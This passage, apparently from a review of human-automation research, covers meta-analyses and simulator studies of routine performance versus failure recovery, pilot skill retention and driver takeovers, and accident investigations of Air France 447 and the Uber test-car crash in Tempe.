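They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It runs from +1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). One takes every possible pair of conditions and counts the pairs that the two rankings put in the same order (C) and in opposite orders (D). With N pairs in all, of which T tie on the outcome and none tie on automation:

tau = (C − D) / √(N × (N − T))

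Suppose an experiment has a manual condition and two conditions with different degrees of automation. People have the best situation awareness when working manually, and the two automated conditions do not differ significantly. Of the three pairs of conditions, two show lower awareness with more automation, and the third is a tie. Tau is therefore (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2), or −.816. If awareness had been significantly worse in the more automated of the two automated conditions, tau would have been −1.

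Onnasch and her colleagues averaged these values across experiments.

| Outcome, as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) | As predicted / no clear effect / opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 | 12 / 3 / 1 |
| Performance after a return to manual work | 9 | −.337 | .031 | 5 / 3 / 1 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 | 5 / 4 / 2 |
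| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 | 6 / 4 / 2 |

The benefit of automation while it works is well supported, but its disadvantages are less certain. The p-values are one-tailed, so the researchers tested only for effects in the direction they had predicted. That is defensible when theory gives a clear prediction, but some of the experiments found effects in the opposite direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double the values, to about .06 for performance after a failure, .10 for awareness and .11 for workload. Only routine performance would meet the usual standard of .05.

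Ranking by significance also discards the size of the differences. In the worked example, tau is −.816 whether the automated groups answered slightly fewer questions correctly or only half as many. The figure of −.337 therefore shows that the orderings tended in the predicted direction, but nobody can use it to work out how much slower or less accurate a particular operator will be. The method may also understate real effects, because small experiments can detect only large differences and so are more likely to produce ties.

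Loss of awareness is the usual explanation for the trade-off, but the meta-analysis supports it only modestly. The researchers counted omission and commission errors as signs of low awareness, along with scores from methods such as the freeze technique. This makes some sense, since a person who follows bad advice has not noticed that it is bad. But it means the measure of awareness partly consists of the poor performance that low awareness is supposed to explain. Wickens, one of the four researchers, has since described the effect on awareness as weak and cautioned that the correlation does not establish a cause.

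### Analysing information or choosing the action

The four researchers also looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger. Its strength seemed to depend on whether the automation only gathered and analysed information or also selected or carried out an action. For example, an aircraft's collision-avoidance system could highlight the most threatening aircraft nearby and leave the response to the pilot, or it could order the pilot to climb. The number of tasks, the participants' expertise and the type of display made no apparent difference.

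Six of the 18 experiments compared systems on both sides of this boundary. Their average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a return to manual work, much stronger than in the full set. To explain this, the researchers proposed that choosing an action helps people keep track of a process, because people remember what they produce themselves better than what they are given. They advised designers to keep operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual control is a serious concern.

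The −.90 figure rests on very little evidence. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a return to manual work, with values of −.816 and −1, and both came from a group that included Onnasch and Manzey. The researchers also found the boundary by searching through several possible explanations after seeing the data, and such a search sometimes turns up a pattern by chance.

An experiment outside those six had different results. Endsley and Kaber had 30 people perform a dynamic control task at various levels of automation, during which the system failed several times. Having the computer carry out actions helped most under normal conditions but hurt recovery after failures. When the computer selected the option, however, people had higher awareness and lower workload. If handing over the choice put people out of the loop, their awareness should have fallen. Perhaps carrying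 out an action matters more for staying in the loop than choosing it, at least when events move quickly.

Endsley and Kaber also found that performance was worse when people and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. This result casts doubt on the popular idea that a medium level of automation combines the advantages of manual control and full automation, which Endsley and Kiris's experiment had seemed to support. The meta-analysis casts further doubt on it, because each increase in automation, even at low levels, seemed to bring some extra risk along with its benefits.

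One of the 18 was a robotic-arm experiment that illustrates the boundary. Participants at Michigan used three camera views to move a simulated version of a space agency's arm. Some worked manually, some had an orange line on the screen that showed how far they were from the correct path, and some had an autopilot that followed the line. After several hours of practice with perfect automation and six successful trials, everyone received the wrong coordinates on the seventh. The line now led into a table, and the warning meant to sound near hazards also failed.

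Wickens reports that speed and accuracy had improved with each step up in automation. On the seventh trial, people with the autopilot did worst at keeping the arm away from the table and the surrounding no-go zone, while the performance of people with only the line suffered little. He counts the line as support for situation awareness. One could equally call it a recommended path, and then the important difference between the groups would be whether the person or the autopilot controlled the arm. That interpretation would fit Endsley and Kaber's result better than the proposed boundary does.

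### Can a better display soften the fall?

If people fail because they cannot see the information the machine is using, a designer might improve the display without changing the automation. Wickens calls this a possible "free lunch" because it would reduce the harm from failures while keeping the benefit of routine use.

Fitri Trapsilawati tested the idea in Singapore with 48 participants who had some experience of air traffic control. They had to keep aircraft safely apart using an aid that recommended manoeuvres. The aid worked perfectly for several blocks of traffic, then recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. Controllers normally use a flat map on which height is hard to judge, and half the participants also had a display that showed the aircraft from the side.

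According to Wickens, participants without the extra display did much worse on that first failure than when the aid was right. Participants with the display had a far smaller drop. They also answered more questions about the traffic correctly when the simulation froze, and did slightly better on routine trials.

This is encouraging, but more specific than Wickens's term "transparency" might suggest. The side view gave people the information they needed to see that the aid's recommendation was wrong, but it did not explain how the aid had reached it. A display may help much less when the machine makes mistakes that nobody can see in the raw data. The experiment also did not include a failure of a less automated aid, so it cannot show whether the display removed the trade-off or just helped everybody.

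### How far the results carry

The experiments isolate causes well. Skitka's two groups faced the same events on the same screens, so the aid very likely explains the difference between their error rates of 41 percent and 3 percent. It is less clear how often working operators would make such errors.

Automation fails often in laboratory experiments. Skitka's aid went wrong about once every five and a half minutes, and the programs in the gauge experiment missed between 12 and 44 percent of faults. The equipment fault that investigators considered after the Strasbourg crash was far rarer. People who see a machine fail repeatedly have good reason to keep watching it, so these experiments may underestimate how badly supervisors respond to a failure they have never seen before. Wickens argues that performance is worst on the first failure because it is completely unexpected. But each participant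 has only one first failure, so an experimenter studying it gets a single measurement per person after hours of preparation.

Short training probably has the opposite effect. A student who learned the task an hour ago lacks long experience of how the system tends to go wrong, and has no checklist built up from other people's mistakes. Because people in most of these experiments had only recently learned the task, their return to manual work can show whether they have lost track of the current situation, but it cannot show much about Bainbridge's other worry, that skills fade over months and years of watching.

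Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis. The three that used experts did not show a different pattern, but three experiments are too few to rule one out. Professionals also seem to make the errors that Skitka found. In a related simulation that Aviation Today describes, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, and later said in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The trade-off is less certain for professionals, because studies in simulated nuclear control rooms have challenged it.

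## Simulator and test-track studies with pilots, plant operators and drivers

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubt that the routine-failure trade-off holds for skilled people doing realistic work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that of the four experiments in Onnasch's meta-analysis that did not use students, three measured situation awareness, and none of those three found a significant difference between degrees of automation. One of the four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise, so it was hardly a test of experts.

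### A stuck valve in a nuclear control room

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reported an experiment with licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which models a whole nuclear plant. Researchers at the Halden laboratory in Norway had run the experiment in 2002, though not to test the trade-off. Eight crews of three tested the plant's pressure relief system, a set of valves that open when the pressure gets too high. They worked under four degrees of automation, one manual and three in which a computerised procedure system did progressively more of the work.

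Each scenario had three phases. The crew first spent about 30 minutes on a periodic test, opening and closing 16 small pilot valves and checking that the larger relief valves closed. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open, and the operators were supposed to shut the connected block valve. Next, a fault elsewhere in the plant, such as a leak, brought the relief system into use. The crew now had to close the block valve quickly, or the temperature would drop and the plant would lose coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically and the stuck valve caused the same problem again. The experimenters wrote four versions of the scenario, each with a different stuck valve and fault, and assigned them at random to the four degrees of automation.

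If the trade-off applied to these crews, their workload and situation awareness should have decreased as the procedure system did more, and they should have handled the stuck valve worse. Jamieson and Skraaning found no significant effect on workload or on how the crews handled the failure, and situation awareness increased with automation rather than decreasing.

The experimenters measured awareness with a questionnaire after each scenario. The operators rated eight plant readings on a six-point scale from unimportant to very important, and their score was how often they agreed with plant experts about which readings mattered. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reported a borderline overall difference between the four conditions (p = .05). They later reported a steady rise from the least to the most automated condition (p = .01).

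In contrast, the operators themselves rated their cooperation with the automation lower as it increased, and they reported more of the difficulties that researchers associate with being out of the loop. Both effects were statistically clearer than the overall effect on awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning gave more weight to the performance results and concluded that the trade-off is of little use to designers of complex systems.

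### Five objections

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). The group consisted of three of the four researchers who conducted the meta-analysis and the human factors researcher Angelina Sebok. They welcomed the attempt at realism but made five objections.

Wickens and his co-authors objected first that the procedure system itself never failed. A valve failed, and the system was available to help the crew manage the plant. It would not be surprising if a more capable assistant that kept working left people no worse at handling a fault, or even made them better at it. They wanted a test in which the system suddenly became unavailable, recommended a wrong step, or did not report a critical problem.

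Mica Endsley agreed with most of their other objections but rejected this one because she thought the stuck valve was representative of many real automation failures. Jamieson and Skraaning also pointed out that the procedure system could not continue past the stuck valve, so the crew did lose its help. But a crew can see that a system has stopped, while a wrong recommendation may look right, as it did to many of Skitka's students. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how licensed crews handle bad advice.

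A further objection was that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could test only half of the trade-off. Another experiment from 2002, run in a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF, measured both halves. Jamieson and Skraaning report that automated procedures made routine work more efficient, while the degree of automation had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. However, most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators. They also worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system.

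The objection about the awareness measure is harder to answer. Wickens and colleagues noted that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether it is open or closed. Endsley added that the questionnaire came at the end, when the crew might have worked everything out. A crew that took ten minutes to find the stuck valve could give the same ratings as one that found it in ten seconds.

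Jamieson and Skraaning replied that nobody has adequately validated any awareness measure for process control. They also complained of a double standard, since the meta-analysis had itself counted people's errors as signs of low awareness. The complaint is fair, but it does not make their own questionnaire better. The rise in scores is weak evidence that the more automated crews followed the plant more closely during events.

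In 2024 Joost de Winter and Yke Bauke Eisma widened this dispute about measurement. They argued that human factors research relies on invalid concepts, such as situation awareness, and cited work in which awareness scores correlated poorly with performance. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025), a reply, accuses them of cherry-picking.

### How much can eight crews show?

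The fourth objection concerned statistical power, which is the chance that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. Suppose more automation slows crews by 30 seconds on average, and the slowdown has a standard deviation of 30 seconds across crews. An experiment that compares two conditions with eight crews would miss the effect about a third of the time. Jamieson and Skraaning had found no significant effect on performance, but with so few crews they could easily have missed a moderate one.

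*The Harder They Fall?* (2020) defends the conclusions of the original analysis. It reports a calculated power of .94 after adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). This is better evidence than the original analysis, and it makes a large average effect unlikely.

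However, an experiment with eight crews could easily miss the rare, serious failures that matter most in a nuclear plant. If heavy automation caused one crew in 20 to fail badly, the chance that all eight crews would avoid such a failure would be 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent.

The last objection was that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the operators' opinions too readily. They replied that the operators might have disliked the automation because it was unfamiliar, and that experiments would be unnecessary if opinions were enough. Self-ratings are a poor guide to awareness. But experienced operators may recognise that an arrangement would cause trouble in harder conditions, even if they coped with it during the test. Their complaints are a reason to test more difficult scenarios, but they do not show that performance fell.

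### Other evidence from control rooms

Halden researchers also looked for signs of the problem in a 2009 experiment with much more extensive automation. The automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half reactor power, while operators who had never used such a system helped when something failed. The researchers combined performance scores, video, interviews and experts' live judgements to find moments when operators were out of the loop. They identified 17 probable cases and asked plant experts to examine them. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, the expected loss of performance did not occur.

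They also tried to check experts' classification of six scenarios from a 1998 experiment as high or low automation. They counted how often and for how long the automatic devices acted, and in some versions subtracted the operators' manual work. Almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula. The problem of ranking the two hospital systems described earlier therefore also arises in practice. If nobody can say which of two arrangements is more automated, the trade-off can't be used to predict which is riskier.

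Some evidence from simulated nuclear plants is more favourable to automation. In one comparison of paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures, people using the most automated version performed well and had a lower mental workload, but also had lower situation awareness. This roughly fits the expected trade-off, at least while the automation works.

### What counts as an automation failure?

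In 2024 the dispute turned to what counts as a "failure". Skraaning and Jamieson argued that experimenters had relied too much on one kind, in which an automatic function suddenly stops working for no apparent reason. Their article appeared with 15 commentaries. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) sets out their classification of failures.

| Kind of problem | Examples |
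|---|---|
| Elementary failure | A programming error produces wrong output, or the automation loses power |
| Systemic failure | A faulty sensor misleads the automation, or two automatic systems work against each other |
| Breakdown between person and automation | The system enters a mode the operator does not expect, or blocks an action the operator needs to take |
| Human or organisational slip | An operator sets the system up wrongly, or has had too little training |

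In a systemic failure, automation can produce a dangerous result even if every part does what its designers intended. In a commentary, Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of driving automation and found only two that used a systemic failure. Many of the others used takeover scenarios that resembled one another.

Experts may be able to anticipate some kinds of failure but not others. In most experiments failures come at random, so participants can learn only how often they happen. A working pilot or operator may know that a system becomes unreliable in certain weather or with certain equipment out of service, and watch it more closely at those times. Laboratory experiments give people little chance to use such knowledge, so they may underestimate how well experts monitor automation.

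Endsley criticised the classification for mixing causes with effects. For example, a person might switch automation off by accident because the controls are badly designed, but the scheme lists this as a human slip. She also saw no evidence that people respond differently to each kind of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had wanted to sort failures, not model their causes, and that they had attributed most slips in their list to factors such as poor training or excessive workload. They accepted that evidence on human responses was missing and said they were running experiments to collect it.

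Endsley also argued that crews in the nuclear experiment would expect a stuck valve after the first scenario and had no competing tasks to distract them. Jamieson and Skraaning said she was wrong about the tasks, since the operators were dealing with several plant problems at once. They also reported that crews varied widely in whether and when they thought of using the block valve, so the later scenarios had not become easy.

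The conditions were in random order, which helps prevent practice from favouring one degree of automation. But a fourth stuck valve is still less surprising than the first. If automation is harmful mainly when a failure is unexpected, the experiment could have missed that harm under all four conditions.

Jamieson and Skraaning also saw no significant effects in the other experiments with non-students, while Endsley saw trends towards worse performance with more automation. One experiment had six participants (p = .16), another had three participants per condition (p = .07), and the third had 20 air traffic controllers (p = .14). Combining the three p-values with Fisher's method, a standard technique, gives about .04. Adding the p-value of .78 from the nuclear reanalysis raises this to about .10. The calculation is rough because the experiments measured different things, but it shows that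 there is some evidence, though not strong evidence, for a trade-off among experts.

Endsley argued that the trade-off only makes problems more probable, so a few contrary results do not refute it. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that its supporters present it as a universal prediction. If it holds only for some tasks and some people, designers need to know which ones. Wickens and colleagues were more cautious in their original reply than either side was in 2024, and said it was an open question whether the trade-off applies to real work.

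### Pilots and mode awareness

Pilots change what is automated many times during a flight, whereas arguments about the degree of automation depend on that degree staying the same for a while. They program a route into a flight management system, a computer that can guide the aircraft along it, and choose among modes that control height, speed and direction in different ways. Mode awareness means knowing which modes are active and what they will make the aircraft do next.

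Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how pilots use cockpit automation in the early 1990s. They first asked pilots about problems on real flights and observed pilots training to move from older aircraft to computerised ones. They then designed a simulated flight around the difficulties they found, and had 20 experienced pilots fly it on a device built to teach the flight management system.

The pilots could make the system work in standard situations but had many difficulties in unusual ones, especially under time pressure. Some could not explain why an input had produced the result they wanted. They tended to keep to a few familiar methods, so they had little reason to learn how the rest of the system behaved. The aircraft could also change mode without a direct command from the pilot, and the displays gave weak feedback about what had happened.

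Sarter and Woods concluded that the usual focus on switching from automatic to manual flight was too narrow. Pilots often had trouble when they moved gradually between combinations of modes, mostly during busy climbs and descents. This fits the earlier prediction that mode errors affect alert, busy operators as well as bored ones. It also suggests that experiments in which automation is either on or off leave out a large part of a pilot's job.

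The simulated flight consisted of situations that Sarter and Woods already knew to be difficult. It could therefore reveal gaps in pilots' knowledge that might otherwise stay hidden for years, but it could not show how often those gaps cause trouble on ordinary flights.

### Which flying skills fade

Bainbridge had also predicted that operators would lose their skills if they only watched. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested this with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. They flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches, in which a pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. The experimenters had the second pilot in the cockpit carry out the participant's instructions without giving advice.

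To test physical skills, Casner and colleagues had the pilots fly with the autopilot, then by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make), and then by hand without it. On the arrival, pilots strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 4 of 48 occasions with the autopilot, 11 of 48 with the flight director and 7 of 48 with neither. The differences were not statistically significant. The pilots' handling had therefore lasted well, even though only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all these aids switched off.

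The missed approach was harder. Pilots strayed from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions in one of the two hand-flown conditions and on 2 of 32 in the other. Skills that are adequate in a calm phase of flight may be less so during such a hectic manoeuvre.

Casner and colleagues also tested the mental skills of flying. Pilots had to navigate with radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, a skill none of them had been practising. Almost all tuned the first beacon correctly. But they missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet on 5 of 32 occasions, and those errors averaged nearly 4,700 feet.

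In another test, the experimenters secretly disabled the automatic warnings and introduced three instrument faults. Two affected only the pilot's own heading indicator or altimeter, so the pilot could confirm the fault by checking other cockpit instruments. The third made every airspeed reading wrong, so comparing the displays would not reveal it. Overall, pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with navigation and recognising faults than with controlling the aircraft.

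About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, 12 percent when flying by hand with the flight director and 7 percent when flying by hand without it. This mind-wandering was associated with their performance on the mental tasks but not with their handling errors. Perhaps pilots who keep checking the computer's work retain the skills needed to do without it. Or pilots who were better at navigation may have found it easier to stay interested.

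Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before they came to rely on automation, so they could not measure decline directly. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer helps fill this gap. They trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their ability to remember procedures and keep track of the flight deteriorated significantly.

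These results modify Bainbridge's argument. She expected former experts to become clumsy at the controls, but experienced pilots seem to lose their mental skills sooner than their manual ones. An airline that has its pilots steer by hand while a computer handles the navigation may be giving them practice in the skill that needs it less. However, the tests of mental skill were harder than most real flights, because pilots normally have working alerts and a colleague who speaks up.

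### What drivers do with spare attention

Car drivers have far less training than pilots or nuclear operators. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) combined simulator and road studies of two kinds of automation. Adaptive cruise control keeps a distance from the car in front while the driver steers. Highly automated driving controls both speed and steering.

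| Measure | Manual driving | Adaptive cruise control | Automated speed and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload as drivers rated it, from 0 to 100 (32 studies) | 43.5 | 38.6 | 22.7 |
| Tasks completed on a screen in the car, with manual driving set at 100 (12 studies) | 100 | 112 | 261 |

Most of the change comes with automatic steering. A driver who steers has to look at the road and make a correction at least every three seconds or so, which leaves little time for a screen. Once the car steers as well, drivers can look away for much longer. The figure of 261 measures how much attention they had to spare, not necessarily how they would have chosen to use it, because experimenters often used the screen task to measure workload.

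Automation could raise or lower situation awareness, even in ordinary drivers. Drivers who were instructed or otherwise motivated to look for objects around them noticed more with automation than without it, while those who took up other activities noticed less. These results support the attentional account of complacency.

It may also help to reconcile the nuclear results with the laboratory ones. Licensed crews who no longer have to read out procedure steps still have a troubled plant to think about, whereas students who no longer have to watch gauges have a separate joystick task to do. Endsley similarly suggested in 2024 that automation can free people to take in more information, but that the benefit disappears when other tasks compete for their attention. Nobody in the dispute had tested this directly by giving licensed crews an unrelated second task.

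### Taking over in time

In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control. The average was about 2.7 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 90 metres in that time, before any braking takes effect.

Drivers took longer to take over when they were holding a device such as a phone, or doing another task that required them to look away from the road. They were quicker in urgent situations and when they got a sound or vibration as the signal to take over, rather than a visual signal or none. Conditions with longer average times also tended to have more variation, with some drivers taking very long. A designer who allows only enough time for the average driver will therefore leave many others with too little.

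Drivers also responded faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. On a real road, a takeover may come after months without a serious problem. A fast initial response is not always a good one, since a driver can grab the wheel within a second and still steer into the next lane.

### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues reported test-track experiments in which drivers supervised a real car that steered and controlled its speed very reliably for about 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. The automation did not respond, so the driver had to brake or steer.

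Of 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it. With a sample this size, the true rate for similar drivers could plausibly be between 19 and 39 percent. The drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Some also received reminders when they stopped supervising, and these kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

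Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had expected the car to deal with the object. In terms of situation awareness, the drivers perceived the object but did not understand that they had to act. The attentional account of complacency cannot fully explain this, because they were looking at the object. The finding fits better with the idea that people who only watch a process do less of the thinking needed to control it.

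The result also shows a limit of driver monitoring. A camera that checks where a driver is looking can detect someone reading a phone, and a reminder can probably get them to look back at the road. But the same camera would have classed many of the drivers who crashed as attentive. To identify them, a system would need to check for signs that the driver was preparing to act, such as a foot moving towards the brake.

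The test track may have made the drivers too relaxed, because they knew that researchers had arranged the drive and some might have assumed that nobody would put them in real danger. A driver might also reasonably choose to run over a garbage bag. These doubts apply more to the figure of 28 percent than to the basic finding that people can watch a hazard approach and still rely on the car to respond.

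Better training is another possible remedy. Work by DeGuzman and Donmez suggests that teaching drivers about their own responsibilities may improve their understanding of automation more than teaching them a list of the system's limits. Victor's drivers had instructions on both, so instructions alone may not be enough. Letting drivers experience a harmless failure before they use the system on the road might help, since the takeover studies found that previous experience made people take over faster. The benefit could fade after months of driving without a failure, which an experiment lasting an afternoon cannot detect.

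Designers can also show people more of what the automation is doing and why. Several reviews have found that such displays improve awareness and recovery from failures, but Jamieson and Skraaning, who have tested them with professional operators in realistic control rooms, have urged designers to be less enthusiastic. The benefit probably depends largely on whether the display shows the fact that reveals the mistake, as with Trapsilawati's side view for air traffic controllers.

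### The price of realism

Licensed crews have experience and procedures that students lack, and colleagues who may notice what one person misses. These advantages might explain why Jamieson and Skraaning found no loss of performance. If so, laboratory results overstate the danger in well-run control rooms but may still apply to a driver who is alone and has not read the manual.

Simulators are expensive and licensed operators are scarce, so experimenters have to make compromises. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, completed three experiments with novices, then tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator to check whether the findings carried over. Starting with novices allows larger samples, and the later check is valuable because novices may fail for reasons unrelated to automation.

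The Halden researchers have made a different compromise for a series of experiments planned to run until 2026. Skraaning describes a compact simulator of a small reactor in which operators work one at a time. In an example scenario, the automation masks a plant fault as it works toward its own goals, and separate automatic systems counteract each other. Testing operators individually should make it easier to collect enough data on systemic failures, but it means they don't work as a crew.

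Pilots and plant operators know simulators mainly as places where instructors give them emergencies, so they probably arrive more alert than they would be on an ordinary shift. Experimenters can reduce this effect, but not eliminate it, by running a long uneventful session that ends with a single failure, as Victor and colleagues did. With only eight crews, however, this design would produce only eight measurements.

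## Accident investigations

Accident reports can show how people supervise automation on what seems to be an ordinary flight or drive, whereas pilots in a simulator usually expect an emergency. Modern vehicles also keep detailed records, so investigators can often establish what the automation did, and sometimes where the person was looking, to within a fraction of a second.

The BEA, the French air accident agency, states in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that it works only to improve safety and that its investigations "are not intended to apportion blame or liability". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does not assign fault either, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites a law that keeps such reports out of civil suits for damages. But the NTSB names a "probable cause"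 for each accident and lists other factors as contributing, and readers can easily mistake this for a ranking of blame.

### Air France 447

Early on 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left the cockpit, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The aircraft went from level cruise into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, killing all 216 passengers and 12 crew (AeroSafety World, 2012).

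Ice crystals probably blocked Air France 447's pitot probes, tubes on the outside of the aircraft that measure its airspeed, and the speed readings stopped agreeing with one another. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), this led the autopilot to disconnect and the flight controls to switch to "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic protections, at 2:10:05 a.m. UTC.

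One co-pilot took manual control almost at once and raised the nose. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed until it stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never recovered from the stall.

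The pilots had contradictory evidence. The altitude and pitch displays still worked and showed that the aircraft was falling fast with its nose up. But the stall warning depended on data that the computers rejected when the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. Lowering the nose was the right action, but for part of the descent it made the data valid again and restarted the warning, while raising the nose stopped the warning.

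Karp (2012), in *Final AF 447 crash report reiterates speed sensor problems*, quotes the agency's director, who said the pilots "had lost their understanding of the situation". In terms of situation awareness, this was mainly a failure of comprehension, since the crew had working displays and a loud warning.

The French investigators explained the crash as a succession of events that began with inconsistent airspeed readings, followed by "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". According to AVweb, two background conditions also mattered. The co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings, and the authorities knew that the probes were vulnerable but had not required airlines to replace them. This account lists equipment before the pilots because the ice came before their reaction, and the order does not indicate which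 mattered more.

The crash fits Bainbridge's point that operators tend to take over when something has already gone wrong. It is weaker evidence for her claim that skills fade, because the pilots had never been taught the relevant skill. The co-pilot took the controls within seconds, and his inputs caused the stall.

### The Tempe test car

In the second case, a modified Volvo belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was following a test route through Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. Experimental software did all the driving, and one operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene in an emergency. The car was traveling at 39 mph when it hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

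The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's sensor data and from a camera that faced the operator.

| Seconds before impact | What the automation did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drove at 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian by radar and classed her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
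| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classed her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and suppressed braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Continued to suppress braking | Looked up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
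| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator took the wheel | Began to steer left |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also could not assign a pedestrian outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road.

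Uber had introduced the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Other limits in the software probably mattered more than the pause. The software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. A rough calculation with these limits suggests that braking immediately, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have reduced the collision speed only to about 35 mph. To slow down much more, the car would have had to predict the pedestrian's path sooner or brake harder.

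Four nights after the crash, police tested what the operator could have seen. They drove the same car towards an officer who stood near the crash site with a bicycle, in dark clothes and under the same street lighting. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. In the crash, the car was leaving a bend when its sensors first detected the pedestrian, and drivers in a bend rarely look beyond their own lane. Allowing for this, the investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time to stop.

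This estimate looks cautious. The investigators appear to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before impact. But a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover in that time at a steady speed, so the driver could have started braking about a second later and still stopped. The comparison with an "attentive driver" may be too generous, however. An operator watching the road in Tempe would very probably have done better than one who was not, but she might still have waited for the car to react, as some drivers did on Victor's test track.

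### Which cause comes first?

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It found that Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency contributed to the crash, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

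The main objection to this order is that the company's failings help to explain the operator's. The investigators themselves wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Uber nevertheless made the operator its main safeguard in an emergency, and then took away other safeguards:

- **The second operator:** until about five months before the crash, a colleague sat in the passenger seat to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.
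- **The Volvo's own emergency braking:** Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.
- **Supervision:** a camera filmed every operator, but managers rarely looked at the recordings.

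If a company gives someone a job that people predictably do badly, a lapse is partly the result of how the company designed the job. On this view, listing the operator first among the causes makes her what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, and it may have made her later prosecution seem more natural than it was.

The first argument for the order is the operator's conduct. Uber banned phone use at the wheel, and she had completed at least three weeks of training. Yet a television programme was streaming to her phone for the whole trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34 percent of the time that the car was moving on public roads. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records contradict this. The research on complacency mostly concerns people whose attention drifts to other work. It does not easily explain why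 someone would put on a programme before the drive had properly begun, although she may have learned from 73 earlier trips on the same route that she could get away with it.

The pedestrian would probably have lived if the operator had been watching the road or if the Volvo's braking had been on, so asking what would have prevented the crash does not settle the order. The order makes sense as a description of the last safeguard to fail, but it is a worse guide to prevention. The investigators did not use it as one, since all six of their recommendations went to organisations. Uber's own changes included restoring the second operator, keeping the Volvo's braking on and installing a camera system that chimes when the person at the wheel looks away for several seconds.

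### Two BlueCruise crashes

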